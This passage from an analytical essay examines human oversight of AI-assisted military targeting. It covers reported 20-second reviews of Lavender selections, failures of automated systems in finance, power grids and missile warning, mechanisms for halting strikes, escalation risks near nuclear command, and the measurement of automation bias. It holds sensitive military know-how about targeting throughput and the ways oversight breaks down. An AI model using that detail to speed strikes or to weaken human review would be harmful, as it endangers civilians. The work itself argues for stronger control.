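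According to these officers, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. A senior officer identified as B. spent about 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day, checking only that the person was a man. A separate review of the expected harm to civilians followed.

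Twenty seconds may have been enough for that check, but the check could expose only one kind of mistake. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, who would pass the check. Finding out who now carried the phone would have taken far longer. At half an hour each, 37,000 reviews would take 18,500 hours, compared with about 206 hours at 20 seconds each.

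Demand for targets also affected what reached the reviewers. B. said that on days when too few people scored high enough, officers lowered the threshold while their superiors shouted for more targets. Another officer recalled that when a strike did not go ahead, staff moved straight to the next name because so many were waiting.

Lavender marks people, while the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which is often mentioned with it, suggests buildings and other structures. The claims about 20-second checks and a 10% error rate concern Lavender, so they are not evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the Gospel's suggestions.

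The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they call Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and deny using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) add that an analyst must independently examine the basis for any target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must then assess each strike individually.

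Elliott observes that the IDF describe how the process should work, while the officers describe what people did, and much of both accounts could therefore be true. The denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

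Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools, or what other intelligence it used with them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, also acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. Logs showing when each analyst opened a file, which sources they read and when they approved the target would settle much of the dispute.

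### Hurry, rare faults and fatigue

Ten reviewers doing the work of 21 have to go about twice as fast as they should. Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested a similar change in a 2015 pilot study, *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*. Five radiologists reading abdominal scans made major misses in 10% of cases at their normal pace and 27% at double speed. The study was small, but radiologists search images for something that matters, which is close to what an image analyst does.

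Reviewers also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. More accurate targeting software could therefore make each remaining error harder for a reviewer to catch.

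Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff replied in 2007 that many of these misses came from hasty keystrokes, because people who could correct their last answer missed far fewer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Michael Van Wert then found in 2009 that in harder searches people still missed many rare items, even when they could correct themselves. A button that reopens the last file is easy to add and worth having, but it won't prevent all the misses.

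Long watches are a further problem for people who monitor a live feed. The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited comes from Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, which followed reports that British radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate held up if they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests. That schedule doubles the number of people needed unless they can do other useful work between watches. Reading files one at a time is a more active job, so the half-hour limit may not apply to it.

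Lack of sleep makes all of this worse, and staff are likely to sleep least in the first days of a war. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid reported in 1997 that after 17 hours awake, people did a hand-eye coordination task about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. That is a reason to limit shifts even when longer ones would cover a staffing gap.

None of these experiments involved military targeting, so they do not establish its error rate. According to Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that pressure to produce many targets encourages over-reliance on software, but that is a judgement about risk rather than a measurement. A command could measure the effect of time pressure by having its own analysts review the same files at different speeds.

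### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of these systems reply that software creates time for review. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that "in a perfect world" AI takes over technical details so that people can spend more time on matters such as compliance with the laws of war. Kahn also argues that adding human work can do harm. For example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer is more reliable than they are.

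The argument is plausible for targeting. If analysts spent 97% of their time assembling data, as Project Maven's founder recalls, a half-hour review contained less than a minute of analysis. Software that assembled the data in five minutes could cut the review to 15 minutes and still leave ten for analysis. Some of the time saved in Iran also did not come from approving strikes faster. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

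The public evidence mostly suggests that armed forces have not spent the saved time on harder cases. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that commanders use the systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. B. said that the 20-second check "saved a lot of time", but used that time to check dozens of targets a day. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which could have used any spare staff time, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

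The harm from these choices is harder to show. Current and former civilian-protection staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented deaths in Yemen and Iran. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm there rose after the military introduced the software, but the timing alone does not establish that the software caused the rise.

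At least one change has gone in the other direction. After Minab, Palantir changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026). This could direct reviewers to doubtful files, though a second look at the same stale record would add little. To see where its saved time goes, a command can compare the minutes staff spent on its hardest files before and after the software arrived.

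### When review cannot keep up

If the calculation shows too few reviewers and the commander does not decide what to change, reviews will probably get shorter. A rule that keeps unfinished files off the strike list requires the commander to make that decision explicitly.

The simplest change is to have the software send fewer recommendations. Ten reviewers who need half an hour per file can handle about 400 a day and still have some slack. The commander could cap the daily number at that level or raise the score a candidate needs to be recommended. Either way, some real targets will go unexamined. The limit also has to hold on days when commanders want more recommendations, and B. says it did not in Gaza.

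Triage keeps the whole list but divides the time unequally. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 candidates are in towns and get an hour each, while the other 850 are in open desert and get three minutes each. That takes 192.5 hours and keeps ten reviewers busy 80% of the time. But the sorting must be based on the danger to civilians. One of Abraham's sources thought only senior commanders were worth an officer's time to verify. This is triage by military value, and it gave the least checking to junior men whom the army often bombed at home with their families. Sorting must also use evidence besides the target record, because the record may not show the danger to civilians. The record for Minab, for example, described a naval base. The age of the entry and the distance to the nearest homes would be better guides.

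More staff would allow full reviews at the planned pace, but a command cannot train dozens of analysts and lawyers in the week before a war. It has to hire them when it buys the software and count their salaries as part of the price.

The remaining option is to lower the tempo, which has the smallest drawback when the targets are buildings. If all 1,000 candidates were fixed sites, ten reviewers working in shifts could spend half an hour on each and finish in 50 hours, so the last strike would come about two days late.

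## Limiting speed and stopping a chain of errors

Spreading 1,000 strikes over two days gives staff time to discover a mistake, but they also need a way to stop the strikes based on it. This is harder when one program's output goes straight into another, because the second program may act on an error before anyone sees it. Stock markets, power grids and missile-warning centres had this problem long before targeting software did, and official investigators have published detailed timelines of the failures.

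### A sale that fed on itself

By the early afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about European debt had pushed American share prices down. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the federal regulators' joint report, as summarized in Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

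High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon wanted to sell them. With few other buyers, they traded the contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program measured only volume, so it sold faster as this trading increased. The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

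The link between volume and selling amplified the fall. Such a link becomes dangerous when each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one further contract. Suppose other computers resell each contract *k* times within the minute. Each contract the program sells then adds 1 + *k* to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09 × (1 + *k*) contracts in the next minute. Engineers call this figure the gain of the loop. With five resales the gain is 0.54 and the effect dies away, but with 11 it is 1.08 and each round of selling is larger than the last until something interrupts it.

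Targeting software could create a similar loop. Suppose it treats a burst of phone calls as a sign of enemy activity, and people near each strike call relatives and ambulances. If each strike leads to 0.5 more on average, 100 planned strikes become 200. If the average is above one, the target list keeps growing.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause, according to the exchange's account, published by the SEC (the Securities and Exchange Commission). Selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. As the exchange's owner, it has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it.

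A slower sale might have prevented the crash. In an earlier, similar sale, the same fund used some manual trading and programs that also factored in price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

Other pauses that afternoon did harm. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had set their own systems to stop after a sudden fall. While their staff checked whether the prices were real, sellers of some shares found almost no buyers. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of them.

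In June 2010, the SEC therefore approved a five-minute halt across all US exchanges for any stock whose price had swung 10% in the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). A 2026 SEC notice describes a later system that combines pauses with price bands, which prevent trades too far from recent prices.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

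Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had no automatic way to stop its software. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it filled and stopped when the customer's order was complete. A change in 2005 had disabled the count, and nobody had tested the function since, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

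On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The old function then turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares by mistake. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

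Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. The damage ended only when Knight stopped sending the orders.

A limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected it to the software that sent the orders. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limit. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, so at their average rate of growth they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The SEC also found that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the episode.

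Staff should disconnect a faulty system before looking for the cause, because a repair based on a wrong diagnosis can spread the fault. For example, if a software update makes Maven rank targets strangely, the watch officer should be able to stop its recommendations from reaching crews before engineers work on the servers. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect.

### A control room without alarms

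Knight's staff saw that something was wrong, but on 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, did not know that their alarm software had stopped. The table follows the timeline in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Time | Computers | Power lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | Alarm software stalls | |
| 2:41 | Main server fails and the stalled software moves to the backup | |
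| 2:54 | Backup server fails | |
| 3:05 | | First major line touches a tree and shuts off |
| 3:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms still do not work | |
| 3:32 | | Second line touches a tree and shuts off |
| 3:41 | | Third line does the same |
| 3:42 | An operator tells the technicians about the alarms | |
| 4:05 | | The Sammis-Star line shuts off |
| 4:10 to 4:12 | | The regional grid breaks apart |

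The first three lines shut off because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. When one line fails, its power moves to the others, which heat up and sag lower. The first line was carrying 44% of its rated load when it failed, the second 88% and the third 93%, so none was overloaded. *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003) reports that the loss of the Sammis-Star line then triggered the wider cascade. About 50 million people lost power.

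The operators were used to alarms, so they took silence to mean that all was well. Most of the system was still receiving correct data, and they could have monitored the grid by checking their screens one by one, but they had no reason to do so. Neighbouring companies phoned with evidence of trouble. When one reported at about 2:30 that a line had briefly shut off, the FirstEnergy operator dismissed this independent evidence because it did not match his own screens.

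The backup failed because it ran the same alarm software, which was still stalled when it was transferred. Replacing a faulty vision model with a second copy of the same model would be just as useless. After the restart at 3:08, the technicians saw that the programs were running but did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. When the two groups finally discussed a full restart, the operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart.

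The cascade ended when the grid had split into separate islands, some of which had enough generation to keep running. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports the investigators' finding that FirstEnergy could have prevented the cascade by deliberately blacking out a smaller area around Cleveland. The task force estimated that the utility would have had to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand, about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. This remedy depended on working alarms, because an operator who does not know that the grid is failing has little reason to black out part of a city.

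An alarm system therefore needs a way to report its own failure. A common method is to send a regular test message, often called a heartbeat, and trigger a separate alarm if it doesn't arrive. But a heartbeat can also cause trouble, as American missile-warning officers found in 1980.

### False attacks on the warning screens

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada. It relied on satellites that detected the heat of a missile's engine and radars that later tracked the missile itself. The two kinds of sensor measure different physical effects, so an error in one should not affect the other.

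On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a live computer, which distributed the simulated attack across the nuclear command network. Officers contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The officers were also sceptical because relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time.

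*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a new test centre with no electrical connection to the live system, meant to stop test data from causing another false alert. Knight Capital also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because of test data left in a live trading system. It changed that system without checking whether others could send mistaken orders.

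The next series of alarms came from a test message that NORAD constantly sent to other command posts to confirm that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, describes minute by minute what military displays showed during a false alert. The display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its crews to start their engines. A few minutes later its display showed 2,020 missiles. A Pentagon display showed 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.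 NORAD's display stayed clear because its data took another route.

The sensors had detected nothing to support the numbers, which followed no plausible pattern of attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Hart and Goldwater report that all the posts decided within minutes that the data were false. A Pentagon officer still called a higher-level conference, partly to end the incident formally, and this prompted an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again. A software fix made after the first alarm had failed to catch the second.

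NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, a kind of backup FirstEnergy did not have. It removed the number of missiles from the test message and installed a display of what it was sending to others. SAC's duty officers were also now told to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' direct reports, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and only people could order a response. Brown also trusted the human safeguards, but he told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real warning.

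The two-sensor rule explains much of the senators' confidence. Suppose satellites and radars each produce one false alarm a year, at random, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. Both would be wrong at the same time only about once in 26,000 years. That figure doesn't apply when a training tape imitates every sensor at once, which is why the calls to the radar sites in 1979 were so valuable.

### What Petrov could decide

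Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less evidence. He was on duty at a Soviet satellite-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983, a tense month in which a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The satellite system had probably misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

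Petrov told *The Washington Post* in 1999 that he doubted the Americans would begin a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system. Soviet ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first, because missiles would take several minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. He later estimated that there had been about an even chance that the alarm was real.

Keating describes Petrov's choice as a decision not to alert his superiors. By Petrov's account, the alarm had already gone automatically to the general staff, and he reported to his superiors that it was false. He could choose whether to confirm the attack, but he had no authority to launch missiles and could not have stopped his superiors from launching them. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack, since they too could have waited for the radars.

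His reasoning also would not have worked every time. An officer who dismissed an attack because it involved only five missiles would have believed the 1979 training tape, which simulated a massive attack. Giving the next officer a second sensor and the time to use it is safer than relying on that officer to guess well.

### "Stop shooting at us"

In these alarms, people had minutes to prevent an irreversible step. In December 2024, however, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired before the carrier group's staff learned of its mistake. According to Seck's account of the Navy investigation, the group's military lawyer noticed at 11:25 p.m. that a track people had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile had friendly symbols on it. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

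The *Gettysburg* fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. Investigators found that the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. During that time word spread that the ship might be attacking its own side. The ship had also targeted a third American jet but did not fire on it.

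An immediate order might not have saved the first jet, since the missiles were in the air so soon, but it could have ruled out further shots during the next five minutes. The wording of the order also matters, because in standard American fire-control language "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets, while "hold fire" on a designated target includes destroying those missiles if possible.

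The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire. A code word is more useful if it automatically starts an action. The ship could treat "Bittersweet" as an order to hold fire on the track in question, so that the watch captain could stop the next shot before working out what had happened. If the track really was a missile, the captain would have to reverse the order deliberately.

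The data link and the friend-or-foe equipment had been failing for weeks. When either was unreliable, a prepared fallback procedure could have required a voice check with the carrier before firing on anything in the landing pattern. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

### Ways to stop a targeting system

The table adapts the measures from these cases to a targeting system.

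| Measure | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | After two reports of strikes on the wrong kind of building, hold all similar strikes for an hour | Some units miss the order and carry on |
| Rate limit | Cap the number of strikes per hour from any one database | The cap is too high, or staff raise it on a busy day |
| Independent confirmation | Require a new image of a building before approval | The image arrives, but nobody compares it with the record |
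| Isolation | Keep training data and doubtful records out of the live target list | Someone copies them across by hand |
| Fallback mode | Have analysts work from the original images on a shorter list | They are out of practice, or the list is still too long |
| Stop order | Let anyone put a hold on one target | The message does not reach the crew |

A pause is most useful if people can also find the other targets with the same fault. After a report that a strike has hit a school, for example, the software should be able to list every remaining target with a record as old as the school's, or with the same unresolved warning. Strikes on those targets can wait for new images while the rest go ahead. Without such a list, the commander can only stop all the strikes or let them all continue.

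A rate limit reduces the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. If a bad update marks clinics as command posts and staff take two hours to find out, a cap of 10 strikes an hour allows at most 20 strikes in that time, while a cap of 100 allows up to 200. The cap should apply to each source separately, because under an overall cap one faulty database could still supply every target on the list.

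Mistaken stops usually do little harm, although commanders may object that letting everyone order a stop invites them. At the Iran war's average pace of about 340 targets a day, a ten-minute halt to all strikes would have delayed strikes on two or three targets. Aircraft carrier crews already accept such delays on their flight decks. Restarting should require more authority than stopping, so that one person in a hurry cannot cancel the stop.

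Air defence needs a narrower rule for halting, because a mistaken halt during a missile attack can kill people on the ship. Anyone could put a hold on one track, but only a commander could stop the whole battery from firing. The software also needs a safe setting for when it loses contact with headquarters. A strike system should then hold fire, whereas a ship's defences may need to keep firing at fast, low-flying missiles but stop firing at slower aircraft.

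A stop also has to work when the crew's radio is down. Each approval could therefore expire at a set time, after which the crew must ask again. If they could not get through, the strike would stop by default once the approval expired.

### Could two armies have a flash crash?

These measures work within one organisation. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has considered a faulty loop that runs between enemies. In *Army of None* (2018) he warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene.

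Scharre argues that competing militaries automate because each fears being slower than the other. Each also hides how its systems behave, so nobody can test how the two sides' systems will interact. One side's drone might fire at what its software has classified as a threat, and the other side's defences might fire back at the launch site and alert nearby units. The first side's software would then count those alerts as new threats. This could happen with every system following its instructions, as the selling program did in 2010.

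The stock market is a good comparison for the loop, but its remedy would not work as well in war. The Chicago exchange could stop all trading in the E-Mini at once because every trade went through its computers. Two opposing armies have no shared authority that could stop them both. If one side pauses on its own, the other may keep attacking, and may even take the silence as a sign that its enemy's communications have failed. Strikes also cannot be undone, whereas the exchanges cancelled the worst trades that evening.

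War is slower than trading in some respects. A computer can trade thousands of contracts in a second, while a drone or ship needs minutes or hours to reach its target. A war that begins within seconds is therefore unlikely, except perhaps in missile defence or cyberattacks. Human approval adds further delay, but only if the person takes time to look at new information. Officers who approve targets in 20 seconds, as one described doing in Gaza, would add little delay.

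The argument also applies to the false report about the Chinese ship, though events there moved more slowly. Officials had time to check the report, and China's forces were not yet responding, so no feedback loop had formed. If American aircraft had approached the ship and Chinese software had classified them as an attack, officials on both sides would have had to correct two errors at once, with no shared source of information.

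*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which RAND, an American research organisation, tested a related scenario. The speed of the players' autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A single wargame shows how this could happen, but not how likely it is.

Rivals can still agree in advance on partial substitutes for a stock exchange's trading halt. A telephone line between commanders lets one side explain that a launch was a mistake, as long as the other side answers and believes the explanation. Even without an agreement, each side can limit what a false alarm can start by keeping its automatic defences from firing beyond a set distance. This weakens the feedback loop between the two sides even if the enemy does nothing.

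### Does a slower force lose?

Some strategists think being too slow is the greater danger. A ship that waits for a second opinion about a real cruise missile may sink. A rival that expects a slow response may also be more tempted to attack, hoping to destroy its opponent's missiles or command posts before anyone can use them.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin applied this argument to nuclear weapons in a 2019 article in *War on the Rocks*, an online defence journal. They wrote that newer missiles left American leaders too little time to detect an attack, judge it and respond. They proposed that the United States consider an AI-based system to direct its nuclear forces according to responses decided in advance.

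Hart and Goldwater's report includes an argument for acting quickly. A missile from Soviet territory took about 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a submarine could arrive much sooner and destroy radars and command posts. The senators therefore defended SAC's decision to have bomber crews start their engines on doubtful evidence. The bombers might escape if the alarm was real, and the crews could switch the engines off if it was false.

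This suggests taking reversible steps quickly and demanding more evidence for irreversible ones. Operators can move a crew to shelter or point a camera at a suspected launcher after a single alert, but they should normally wait for a second source before firing at it. Reversible steps still carry some risk in a crisis, because an enemy who sees bombers starting their engines may think an attack is coming.

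Forces that can survive a first attack have less need to respond within minutes. Submarines at sea are the usual example. An enemy cannot destroy submarines it cannot find, so leaders can wait to learn whether the warning was real. For a country with such forces, Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would avoid a manageable delay but risk a launch by mistake. Their argument is stronger for a country whose weapons are all in known places, but even there, protecting or moving the weapons would be safer than automating the decision to use them.

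### AI near nuclear decisions

That remedy may become less dependable. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI could help states find submarines and mobile launchers. Leaders who thought their weapons were no longer safe would feel more pressure to use them early. The same technology might improve early warning and the monitoring of arms agreements, but Shanahan expects the dangers of much faster decisions would probably outweigh the benefits.

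Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought indirect use was "all but certain". A president considering a nuclear response also sees reports about troop movements, ships and the enemy's intentions, and AI may have helped produce any of them. Governments' promises to keep people in charge of launch decisions do not prevent this indirect use.

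Suppose a vision model identifies several missile launchers leaving their base. A language model receives this finding in its instructions, summarises intercepted messages, and infers that the crews are preparing to fire. The leader hears that the images and intercepts agree, although the language model's conclusion partly repeats the vision model's finding. The launchers might be leaving for an exercise. The summary would be fluent and plausible, unlike the numbers on the screens in 1980, which were absurd enough to raise doubts.

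Calling a radar site could settle whether missiles were in the air, but no sensor can directly observe whether an enemy intends to fire. Errors about intentions are therefore harder to identify, and an enemy may be trying to cause them. Shanahan lists fake recordings of leaders and manipulated warning data among the possible methods.

He recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, trace how AI in ordinary military systems could influence nuclear decisions, and have specialist teams try to make the systems fail. These measures would not correct a wrong assessment, but with disclosure, a leader's advisers would at least know which conclusions to check against the original images and intercepts.

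Hart and Goldwater advised separating the people who decide whether an attack is under way from those who manage the response, because each job involves different judgements under great pressure. Likewise, a model that assesses the warning should not draft the response options in the same step, since one mistake could then make both the threat and the proposed retaliation look convincing.

The checks have to be ready before a crisis. A missile from Soviet territory would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars needed several of those minutes to confirm what the satellites had detected. In a similar crisis today, staff would have little time to work out which paragraphs of a briefing came from a language model, so whoever writes the briefing should mark them from the start.

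## Measuring whether operators trust the system too much or too little

An adviser who knows which paragraphs of a briefing came from a language model still has to decide how much to trust them. A command can test how well its people judge this by giving them advice it already knows to be right or wrong and recording what they do with it.

### Four outcomes

Suppose two analysts each review 200 recommendations from the same software, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. An analyst can accept or reject each recommendation, so there are four possible outcomes.

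| Advice and response | Name | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | Correct use | 178 | 162 |
| Right, rejected | Algorithm aversion | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong, accepted | Automation bias (error of commission) | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong, rejected | Correct rejection | 18 | 2 |

Both analysts agreed with 180 of the software's 200 recommendations (90%). Analyst A caught 18 of the 20 mistakes, while Analyst B caught only two and could have done as well by rejecting every tenth recommendation unread. A commander who saw only the agreement rate could not tell the two analysts apart. Because that rate equals the software's accuracy, it might also look like a sign of calibrated trust.

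An operator's agreement rate is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*, where *a* is the share of the software's recommendations that are right, *r* is the share of right recommendations the operator accepts, and *w* is the share of wrong ones the operator accepts. Many combinations of *r* and *w* give the same agreement rate, so a test has to report *r* and *w* separately. Suppose analyst A accepts 99% of right recommendations and 10% of wrong ones. Analyst B accepts 90% of both, so B's reviews don't separate good recommendations from bad ones.

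An analyst who recognised a launcher before seeing the software's label did not rely on the label, so testers also need the analyst's answer from before the label appeared, in at least some cases. When the software flags nothing, testers should count that as advice that nothing is there. If the analyst then misses a real target, they should score this error of omission as accepting wrong advice.

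### What "90% accurate" means for one flag

Operators can match their trust to a system's reliability only if they know how reliable it is for the decision they are making. The system's stated reliability figure may not measure this.

Suppose software screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. It flags 90% of the fighters (90 people) and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else (990 people). Its maker could truthfully call it 90% accurate, because it classified 9,000 of the 10,000 people correctly. But only 90 of its 1,080 flags, about 8%, are correct, so an officer who took 90% as the chance that a flagged person is a fighter would trust the flags far too much.

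The share of flags that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of the population who are fighters, *d* is the share of fighters the software detects, and *f* is the share of non-fighters it wrongly flags. If 1% of the population are fighters and the software detects 90% of them, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct. Testers can easily miss the problem if they try the software on a sample that is half fighters, because 90% of its flags will be correct even at the 10% rate.

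The same software is very reliable when it does not flag someone, because only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged people are fighters. Calibrated trust would mean believing its silence and doubting its flags. (The 90% that officers reported for Lavender was the share of its selections they judged correct, which is a different measure.)

### Missed events and wrong directions

The best-known experiment on automation bias measured how people responded when a computer gave no alert and when it gave bad advice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

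Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

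Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. The article's abstract states that the unaided students did better, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong. By the report's figures, students with the aid got about 11 more right on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If they had kept relying on it to the same degree, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than about a fifth of events. That calculation counts every mistake equally, although some, such as missing an engine fire, would be far more serious than others.

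The students also underrated the aid, guessing that it was about 81% reliable in announcing events when it was 94% reliable. Yet they followed most of its wrong directions, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for counting what people do.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no detectable difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's directions or putting the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong directions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. The students were using an unfamiliar simulator, so the size of the effects may not carry over to trained crews.

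### Not looking, or looking and deferring

The students may have followed wrong directions because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked and still believed the computer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias.

Skitka tried to find out which explanation was right. Seventy students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. They saw each source's reliability as a percentage and made 18 choices as the percentages changed. Most chose the more reliable source, and on average they did not favor the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator mostly failed to check the gauges. But comparing two printed percentages is much easier than checking a gauge while steering.

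Some evidence supports the strong form too. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. In a trust game run by Klingbeil and others, among participants who had judged that another player was very unlikely to cooperate, only 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it.

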